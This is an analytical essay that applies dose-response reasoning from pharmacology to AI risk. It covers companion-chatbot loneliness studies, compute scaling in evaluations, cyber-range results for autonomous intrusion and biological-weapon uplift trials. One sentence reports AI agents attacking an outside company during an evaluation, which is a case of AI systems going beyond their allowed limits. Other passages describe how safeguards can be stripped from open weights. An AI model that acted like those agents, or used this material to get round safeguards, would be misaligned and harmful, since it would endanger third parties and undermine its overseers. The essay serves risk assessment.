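A stands for how many would-be attackers can get access, C for how much of the model's ability remains after safeguards, T for how much attackers can use the model, and D for how often monitoring misses them. L allows for leakage, for example through stolen weights or a dishonest employee. Most of these terms describe dose or exposure, but C describes potency, because a safety filter that blocks some answers makes the model less useful to an attacker at every level of use.

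A scheme for vetted users might admit 10% of attackers, leave 80% of the model's ability intact, allow half the normal volume of use and miss half of the misuse. Multiplying these four fractions gives 0.02. If leakage adds 0.01, the exposure factor is 0.03, and a third of the remaining risk comes from leaks that stricter vetting would not stop.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their values are their own guesses, and their dollar estimates for cyber-attacks depend on these values. They assign 2 to downloadable weights and around 0.5 to public access with safety filters. For vetted access, their values range from 0.001 for low-skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most sophisticated, which is higher because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. The ordering seems right, but the numbers could be wrong by a large factor.

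As in the driving example, this formula has no threshold dose when P and h are above zero. In practice P may change. Defenders who have seen a thousand similar attacks may block the next thousand, or the number of attacks may overwhelm them. If P is zero, there is no harm however many attempts are made. But a model that fails every time in a short test may succeed in a longer one.

### The same model with more tokens

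The main objection to separating potency from dose is that inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works, seems to be a dose that changes the potency. A model that fails to solve a problem with 100,000 tokens may solve it with ten million, whereas taking more morphine does not make morphine a stronger drug.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They evaluated up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. On the other five, they tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026, so none is among the strongest today. They ran each model ten times on each task, and in half of the runs told it whether its answers were right. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and it summarised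 its earlier work when the record grew too long. The token budgets were larger than in most published tests, by varying but large amounts.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
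| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The small gains in the last three rows do not all mean the same thing. On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, the token budget grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below the gain on FrontierMath, but the tested range is too narrow to extrapolate that far with confidence. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

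It also matters how a model uses its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Repeated answers added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Someone who has ten answers and no way to check them may not know which to use. This is less of an obstacle when trying an answer shows whether it works, as when a burglar tries keys or a programmer runs code that might crash.

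The objection is right about the facts, but potency and dose are still different things, since a drug's effect also rises with the dose. A benchmark score at one token budget is a single point on a model's dose-response curve, so it is a mistake to treat it as the model's potency. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold with no stated compute budget is implicitly permissive at higher compute.

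Potency in the narrow sense is only part of what improves from one model to the next. Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency from the greatest effect it can have at any dose. Buprenorphine, for example, is more potent than morphine by weight, but its effect on breathing largely levels off as the dose rises. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. They were less consistent in saving tokens on tasks that older models could already solve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller token budgets than most of the later ones. A new model is therefore more like a drug with a greater maximum effect than a concentrated version of the old drug, and an older model can't always catch up by using more tokens.

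The comparison with drugs also fails because a drug's dose-response curve stays much the same after the drug leaves the factory, while people can improve a released model by giving it better tools or instructions. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up throughout and regard their results as a lower bound. A company that tests a model before release measures its potency with the tools available at the time.

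### Companion chatbots

The idea of an overdose fits much better when the harm falls on the user, as it may with a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to for friendship or emotional support. The dose is the time spent talking, which a phone can record. Companion chatbots also have an accepted use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, reports experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger. Companion chatbots therefore meet two of the four conditions for an overdose. It is less clear whether the harm comes from going above some range, or whether anyone can know where the limit lies.

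Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants decided how long to talk, so the trial did not randomise the dose, and someone having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was 28, while the usual worry is about people who spend hours.

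In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised what they call a dose. They altered the internal activity of an open-weight model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. In the terms used here this is potency, because all 2,028 people in the main trial had the same schedule of short conversations every weekday for four weeks. People given the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI company in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. The researchers cite Paracelsus on the dose making the poison, but their results fit poorly with his advice to use a middling dose, because a moderately warm model produced the most attachment and the warmest one put people off. They also found signs of greater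 attachment in people who had a month of conversations than in another 1,506 who had only one, but they had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

A later trial did randomise use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference remained two weeks after the break. This is better evidence that use causes some loneliness, but it is not good evidence for an overdose, because the heaviest users should then have gained most from stopping. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account for longer but did not vary with time spent per day. Participants reported their own daily use, which may have hidden a real difference.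 Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result may not apply to AI companions.

The year-long evidence on companions is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Those who remained more engaged had lower well-being, and the researchers could explain most of the link by the fact that these users spent less time with other people in person. If that is the cause, the harm depends on what the chatbot replaces. An hour taken from dinner with friends would do more harm than an hour taken from television, so the number of minutes that is harmful may not be fixed even for one person.

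"Overdose" is a reasonable word for what people fear, but none of these studies has found the dose at which an overdose begins. To look for that dose, researchers would have to randomly assign people to, say, 10, 30, 60 or 120 minutes a day and follow them for months.

### When strangers bear the harm

A lonely person who learns of a safe limit has a reason to keep to it, but a thief who uses a model to rob strangers does not. The thief takes the "dose" in the sense that he uses the tokens, but other people suffer the effect. The defendant in *Marcus*, who put sedatives in her neighbour's milk, was in much the same position. A maximum dose printed on the bottle would only have helped her choose a harmful amount.

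Warnings and usage reminders might therefore help with companion chatbots, but they are useless against misuse, where someone other than the user has to impose the limit. A developer can vet customers, cap their tokens and watch for attacks, which lowers A, T and D in the exposure factor. A cap does little against a thief with fifty accounts, and if the weights are public, only the thief's budget and patience limit the amount of use.

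A token limit also restricts people who do no harm. A doctor can use the therapeutic index because the patient who runs the risk also gets the benefit. But the same ten million tokens might help one customer prove a theorem and another break into a hospital's computers. A token limit can't be set by asking how much is good for the user, because the harm from the break-in would fall on the hospital's patients.

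## Autonomous cyber-offence

Some AI models can now find flaws in software, work out how to exploit them and carry out a whole intrusion into a computer network without human help. The dose is fairly easy to measure here, as the number of tokens spent on one attack or the number of attacks. The response is harder to measure because, although a laboratory can measure how the chance of a successful attack rises with tokens, the harm across the world's networks also depends on how well their owners defend them.

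### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out the attack alone.

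The table combines step counts from Anterola and colleagues with the completion rates for the last two models in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-4o had 10 million tokens per run and the others had 100 million.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Runs that finished all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
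| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

An earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished only 3 runs in 10, so versions of a model with the same name can differ in potency.

The success rates of zero have the same weakness as a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) from a small study, because a small number of trials can miss a real effect. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Opus 4.6 at under 5%, but ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

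This network had no security staff, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so even a 60% completion rate is weak evidence of how an attack would go against a company whose staff would notice the intruder at step 5.

The models got further with more tokens, and AISI thinks recent ones would have kept improving beyond 100 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on shorter tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

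The relation between blood lead and IQ has the same form, and in both cases the formula is inaccurate at very low doses. Extending AISI's illustration to lower token counts gives a success rate of zero at about 1 million tokens. But a model may need only a few thousand tokens to exploit an easy flaw, so 1 million tokens is not a threshold dose.

It is less obvious whether an attacker should use the tokens for one long attempt or many short ones. Twenty-five runs of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 50 million. If each short run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, far more often than the single long run. But a 5% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, and then repeating the runs would not help. The real pattern is probably a mix of the two. About 8% of AISI's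 tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so some attacks seem to need a long run.

AISI also measured cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that work. This cost is high when token budgets are too small to achieve anything, falls as budgets grow, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. So there is a token budget, or dose, at which an attacker spends the least per success. That dose need not be expensive, since the average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10.

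### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to challenge models for some time. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for models to find. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the improvement over Sol is too large to be luck.

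Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median solution took 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run. In pharmacological terms, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same effect as its predecessor at a smaller dose. Sol seemed to have a lower maximum effect, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

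Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several features of the test that limit what it can show about real companies. The network had automated security controls but nobody monitoring it, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

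The models still fail some of the time when they attack real products. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, sets them challenges on actual software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" class.

There is no comparable Zero Energy result for Claude Fable 5.2, because AISI has so far run only OpenAI's models on that range. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Fable's safeguards are similar to the coatings drug companies use to make opioid tablets hard to crush, so that people can't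 easily inject them. The drug is just as potent, and the protection lasts only until someone finds a way round the coating.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

Evidence from outside the laboratory came late. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September 2026 software makers were already issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one in early November. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had apparently begun while people were still reporting that they could not see one, which illustrates why a lack of observed harm is weak evidence of safety.

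*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

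This suggests that the extra harm so far comes more from the number of attempts than from new kinds of attack. That change may still matter a lot. Suppose an intrusion takes £5,000 of a skilled person's time and works one time in ten. A thief who wants to make a profit will ignore any target worth less than £50,000. If an AI model does the same work for £150, with the same success rate, every target worth more than £1,500 becomes worth attacking, including a corner shop that used to be safe because it was not worth the trouble.

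Each organisation may still have something like a threshold. A company that installs updates promptly and watches its network can withstand attacks that would ruin a careless one. But defences vary a great deal, and some organisations have left a password or an old server exposed for years. As in the earlier case, the individual thresholds are no longer visible when many organisations are counted together, and this is probably the best description of ordinary cybercrime. It also implies that defenders can change the curve, because a company that fixes its oldest mistakes raises its threshold.

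### Pricing the added harm

In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues tried to put a price on this, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but excludes the theft of trade secrets. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

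They then divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to sabotage on a national scale. For each kind they chose a number of attempts, a success rate and an average loss, so that the total came out right. Next they assumed how many extra attempts would follow if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and how many of those would succeed. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 existing attempts a year, 10% more with AI, a 60% success rate and a $4 million loss each time:

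5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. For scale only, the researchers compare this with $1 billion, a figure from a California law that applies to single incidents. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

The answer moves in proportion to the baseline.

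| Assumed cost of cybercrime a year | Added harm with public access | Exposure that keeps added harm to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

Almost everything else in the calculation is the researchers' own assumption, as they say repeatedly. Three of their choices affect the result a lot, though not all in the same direction.

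The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes directly from The Last Ones, which had no defenders. A second method in the same paper, which multiplies estimated success rates for each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the estimated added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, though existing criminals could presumably use the model too. If they got the same improvement in the six kinds of attack where the paper assumes one, the total would rise by another $96.5 billion, more than doubling.

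Finally, the researchers assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. They estimate that if AI defences cancelled the whole increase in common attacks such as phishing, $18.25 billion of added harm would remain. They conclude that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines. This is true when they change one assumption at a time, but the harm falls to about $550 million if the lowest baseline is combined with the 8.4% success rate and complete success against common attacks. That combination is unlikely, since no defence stops every phishing email, but it shows that even the paper's firmest conclusion depends on its assumptions.

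The paper also proposes a series of triggers for extra safeguards. The lowest is reached when a model first completes The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. The researchers chose it because no model before 2026 had done this, and they say it would stand even if their dollar figures changed. This trigger is an action level, and their figures give little reason to treat it as a threshold dose. In their calculation, a model that never completes The Last Ones still adds $49.9 billion in harm. With 2 completions in 10, the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5, the total rises to $55.9 billion. Most of the estimated harm comes from common attacks and occurs even below the trigger.

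The trigger is also noisy. To guard against flukes, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but a single success always satisfies that condition. The trigger can miss a real capability too, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 20 would fail all of ten runs about 60% of the time.

It is unknown whether real safeguards come close to the 1.5% target. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyber-attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% isn't directly comparable to the target, because it is a share of requests and the target is a share of harm. It may understate the risk, because someone whose request fails can try again, or overstate it, because an intrusion usually takes many requests and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts.

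### Four to seven months

Limiting access to one company's model helps only while attackers can't get an equally good one elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI compared the leading open-weight models with closed ones and found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short tasks. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

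The open models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards. Its developer cannot monitor how they use it, and cannot recall it the way a drug company can recall a faulty batch.

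If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI warns against such extrapolation because open developers may be unable to repeat the largest recent jumps. But the NCSC's findings show that attackers don't need the best model. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to free hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The resellers are the leakage term, L, in the exposure factor described earlier.

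While closed models remain more capable than open ones, defenders who can use the strongest models have a chance to find and repair flaws before open models can find them.

### Do defenders gain at the same dose?

Defenders have been using that time. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, on companies that now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it would let all users use it to search source code for flaws, while blocking riskier requests.

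Attackers and defenders need the same number of tokens to find a flaw, but an attacker can use it at once. A defender has to write a repair, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it. The defender also has to find nearly all the flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its developer finds and fixes 90. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one.

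That example assumes the two searches are independent, and they may not be. Two people who run the same model on the same program will tend to find the same flaws. If they found exactly the same flaws, a developer who searched first would leave the attacker nothing to find. The balance therefore depends on who searches first and whether the attacker later gets a better model, neither of which is determined by the number of tokens.

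Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses very little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital's defensive agent that shuts down the wrong machine causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent.

The most promising defence may be to prove mathematically that software has a certain security property, which is sometimes possible and removes whole classes of flaw. A computer can check such a proof, which covers every input within stated limits, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. AI models may make this work much faster, since Anthropic reports that its newest ones took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem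 into a form that a computer can check.

In the earlier formula for expected harm, a sound proof sets P to zero for the attacks it covers, which is as close to a real threshold as anything in this field. But a proof rules out only the failures that its authors described, and only if their assumptions about the hardware and surrounding software are right. It would not help a company that had left a password on a public website, and the NCSC's evidence suggests that attackers mostly exploit mistakes of that sort.

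### Lithium or lead

Autonomous cyber-offence could be compared to a drug such as lithium, whose helpful and harmful doses are close together. It is valuable for finding flaws in one's own systems, but the harmful use is very similar. The harms are numerous, but people can usually recover from them. Banks refund stolen money, and companies restore their files from backups. Doctors manage lithium by checking patients' blood often and reacting early. The equivalent here would be to watch for attacks, repair flaws quickly and tolerate some losses, as shops tolerate some theft.

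The comparison with lithium has a flaw, because the margin here lies between two users rather than two amounts. The first reading is attractive because the losses are recoverable, which is reasonably true of the attacks the NCSC described in November.

The overdose idea applies much less well to power stations, water supplies and hospitals, because a society can't learn how many attempted attacks it can tolerate by having a few disasters. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Harm on that scale fits the model of many small chances better, and lead or radiation is a closer comparison than lithium.

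Anterola and colleagues give this danger almost no weight in their total. They assume that AI would cause about 1.2 extra attempts a year to disrupt critical infrastructure and that one in 500 would succeed, which means about one extra success every 400 years. They put the success rate for human attackers at one in ten. If AI-assisted attempts did as well, there would be an extra success about every eight years, each costing $3 billion. The researchers chose the low rate because they did not expect a model like Mythos Preview to help much with attacks that need stealth and rare access. That was a reasonable guess for April's best model. It is harder to rely on after Zero Energy, although that test had no defenders and so did not measure stealth.

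The number of attempts may not stay low, even though the states best able to attack a power grid mostly refrain for political reasons and the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Cheaper attacks bring in people with less to lose, and attempts do not always need a hostile person. In July 2026, AI agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation in which no user intended harm (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

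The two readings can both be right because they concern different harms, just as alcohol can have a best amount for overall health and no safe amount for breast cancer. Theft and ransomware can have an acceptable level even though the population has no threshold for harm. Whether attacks on infrastructure can also have an acceptable level depends mainly on how often AI-assisted attempts would succeed against a defended system, and nobody has published a good measurement of that.

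## Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons use germs or toxins to harm people. Most victims of cyber-attacks recover, but a contagious biological weapon would need to work only once to kill a great many people. Even an increase in risk too small to notice could therefore matter a great deal.

Researchers mostly measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. Uplift is the response, and the dose is the amount of help the model gives, measured in tokens or weeks of use. Most trials give one group a model and another group none, so they compare one dose with zero and can't show how uplift changes in between.

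### Hard stages and impossible stages

An attacker has to complete a series of stages, and failure at any one of them stops the attack. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) lists seven, from forming the intention to releasing the weapon. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of getting through each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. Whether the formula gives a threshold depends on whether any p is zero.

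If one stage in a chain of five is impossible for the people concerned, perhaps because they can't get an essential material, then P, their chance of completing the whole chain, is zero. A model could make the other four stages certain to succeed without adding any risk. This is a real threshold dose, since help does no harm until there is enough of it to make the impossible stage possible.

Now suppose all five stages are merely hard, with a 20% chance of success at each. The overall chance of success is 0.03%, or about one in 3,000. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 25%, the overall chance rises to 0.10%, or about one in 1,000. A small trial would probably miss a gain of five percentage points at any one stage, but together the five gains triple the overall chance. This case has no threshold, because any improvement at any stage raises the overall chance.

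The *ESM3* paper uses a similar argument, taken from Sandberg and Nelson (2020). ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. The paper judges that it could make four of the seven steps easier, but acknowledges that this judgement is subjective. It argues that such a tool can matter even if it can't change the outcome on its own, which is right if the other three steps are possible.

Many real chains probably fall between these two cases, with one stage that is very unlikely to succeed. If that stage has a one-in-10,000 chance and the other four have 20% each, the overall chance is about one in 6 million. Perfect help with the other four would raise it to one in 10,000, which is 625 times as high. Anterola and colleagues point out that even very large uplift from information may not raise the chance of success substantially while the physical stages remain so difficult. This is true of the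 absolute chance, which can't exceed one in 10,000 in this example. But a ceiling on the risk is different from a threshold, and a one-in-10,000 chance is a serious risk if there are enough attempts or victims.

An attacker may also have several routes through a stage, and the stage is impossible only if every route is closed. Measuring each stage on a separate group of volunteers and multiplying the results can badly underestimate the chance of completing them all. If there are five stages, and one person in 100 has an 80% chance at each while everyone else has none, the average success rate at each stage is 0.8%. Multiplying the five rates gives about one in 30 billion, but the true figure is about one in 300, because the people who pass the first stage are the same people who can pass the rest.

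### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

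The participants had five tasks, which together resembled the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. They received only safety training and had to find the methods themselves. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished them, a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to help most with one core task, keeping cells alive and growing. With AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That difference just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

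Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five in a later analysis. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The uncertainty is greater for a process in which several stages must all succeed. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of five stages, the overall chance would rise almost sixfold. With the low end of the interval at every stage, it would fall by nearly 80%, and with the high end it would rise more than 120-fold. The effect is unlikely to be at the same extreme at every stage, but the result is still much less reassuring for five stages than for a single task.

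The trial was also too small to reliably detect whether AI doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Five people finished the core tasks without AI, which may be the most useful result for the question of a threshold. In that laboratory, the tasks were hard for beginners but not impossible. More than half of the internet group managed even the cell task, which many people would have expected before the trial to need a teacher. So if there is a stage that novices cannot complete, it is probably one that the trial left out. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the stages into one project.

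### Did heavier users do better?

Hong and colleagues also made the only direct test of dose in these trials. Within the AI group, total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. On the cell task, heavier use was associated with higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). The researchers say this argues against a simple dose-response relationship, but the interval is too wide to rule one out, since it includes a near-tripling of the odds.

 

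People also chose how much to use the models, as in the first chatbot trial. Someone whose cells kept dying may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The test covered only the cell task, which most people could do without help. The range of doses was also narrow, since the heaviest user used fewer tokens in eight weeks than an AI agent uses early in a single run on The Last Ones.

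Even a flat relation between dose and effect would not show that a small dose is harmless. The first few questions might supply most of the benefit and the next thousand add little, in which case the curve would be steepest at the lowest doses, as it is for lead.

The models date from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about the potency of current ones. It does suggest why beginners got so little help from the older ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell. Anthropic expects that sufficiently advanced models may supply some of the practical knowledge that people otherwise learn only by working beside someone experienced.

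### Tests at a computer

The results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times, which is a large effect. The paper describes novices with model access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.

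Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

AI gave no advantage on one set of problems, for which the researchers had given everyone the key published paper. The group without AI scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already contained the information the model would have helped people find, although they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If they are right, the same help can be a large dose of uplift for one person and almost none for someone who already has good sources.

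These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial. Models from the same period helped a lot with finding and interpreting information but little with physical work, so they raised the probability of success at some steps in the chain much more than at others. But models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. The novices limited what the models could achieve, and an agent that does the work itself would remove that limit.

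### What experts gain

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI models than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Early evidence that models help was weak. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise and found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without a model.

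Both tests used models that are now very old. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported how specialists rated Claude Mythos 5.1 after trying to develop attack scenarios with it. The biologists' median score for uplift was 2 out of 4, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert, and one of the three chemists gave it 0. The specialists nevertheless thought the scenarios were largely feasible. These are opinions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with specialists who worked without the model.

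The model tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when someone objected. Users who knew what to challenge caught its errors, while others left them in their plans. A model's potency therefore depends partly on the user, much as a drug's effect depends on what else the patient has taken.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. It judges that the model can't replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. With the model's safeguards in place, Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible", which is a claim about an acceptable level of risk, not a threshold dose. In June, Anthropic said that the previous model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

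An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably can't replace those specialists, but objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. It also questions the dose of computing the model received in one automated test of biological design. The model had a million tokens, worth about $50, while its human competitors had two to three hours, which would cost several times as much.

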